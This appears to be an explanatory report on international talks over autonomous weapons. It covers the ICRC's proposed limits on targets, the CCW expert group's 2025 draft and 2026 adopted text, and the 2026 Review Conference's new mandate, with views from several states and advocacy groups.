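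In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.

The limit on objects addresses a problem closely related to that of changing rules. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use. The bus looks the same throughout, so a weapon that recognized it perfectly still couldn't determine whether an attack was lawful. A tank remains a military object, so the limit removes many of the cases in which a scene looks familiar but the right decision has changed.

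Limiting a weapon to certain types of target doesn't remove mistakes in recognition. A weapon that may attack only rocket launchers can still attack a crane lorry that it mistakes for one, and an army can still hit its own tanks. The limit also rules out attacks on some lawful targets, such as a house that fighters are using as a command post, unless a person makes the decision.

The ICRC says it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. Heller disagrees about surrender, arguing that the law relies mostly on visible signs, such as raised hands or a white flag, and that recognising these is a task for machine vision. He may be right about clear signals, but a wounded man who can't raise his hands is harder to recognise because he may look much like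 a healthy one lying down to shoot. Nobody seems to have published a test of soldiers and machines on such cases, and until someone does, the ICRC's caution seems more reasonable.

### The treaty talks

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. After three years of work, an expert group reached consensus in early September 2026 on a set of "elements" for a possible instrument. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed.

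The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, shows the kinds of control states were considering. It would limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks for a weapon acting by itself. People would have to be able to deactivate a weapon in time, or it would need a mechanism to disable or destroy itself. The software wouldn't be allowed to change the mission significantly without a person's involvement, including by learning during use. The draft would also prohibit weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires.

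A week later, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the adopted version requires "control and human judgment" and specifies how people should exercise them, according to an unofficial automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair said it also requires that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances.

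The definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on what its designers intended. In another automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair explained that a weapon still meets the definition if a person chooses a whole class of targets, such as tanks, and the weapon picks among them. Choosing a specific group, such as one formation, is different. A drone that can only follow a lorry its operator has picked would therefore probably fall outside the definition, while one that can also search for lorries by itself would fall within it.

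In the final negotiations, states removed some of the wording most relevant to performance. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the adopted text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and says Russia and the United States insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate also complained that a few countries had made fundamental changes at the last minute. In August, the ICRC had urged states to keep the requirement that weapons be adequately predictable and reliable, because human control depends on it.

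This seems a worse loss than weaker wording on human control would have been, because a commander who sets limits in advance has to know how the weapon will behave within them. Some states could argue that the requirement to understand a weapon's effects still implies adequate testing, but others could read it less strictly. Türkiye, for instance, put on record that the text doesn't require constant direct human control or create new legal standards.

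The Review Conference followed, running from 16 November until early on 21 November. Anews reports that the expert group has a new mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and is to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites Swiss radio and television.

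Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Much like Heller, it also says autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, but a state that accepted Heller's standard would have to prove this for each kind of situation. Supporters of a treaty answer that the technology is spreading faster than the talks are advancing. UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the new mandate a "significant achievement", while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to a second Anews report.

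More than 95 countries supported a treaty during the conference, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. In October, 163 had backed a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a binding protocol. Anews notes that the General Assembly is a possible alternative. Countries could adopt a treaty there without the agreement of the United States or Russia, but it wouldn't bind either of them unless they joined.
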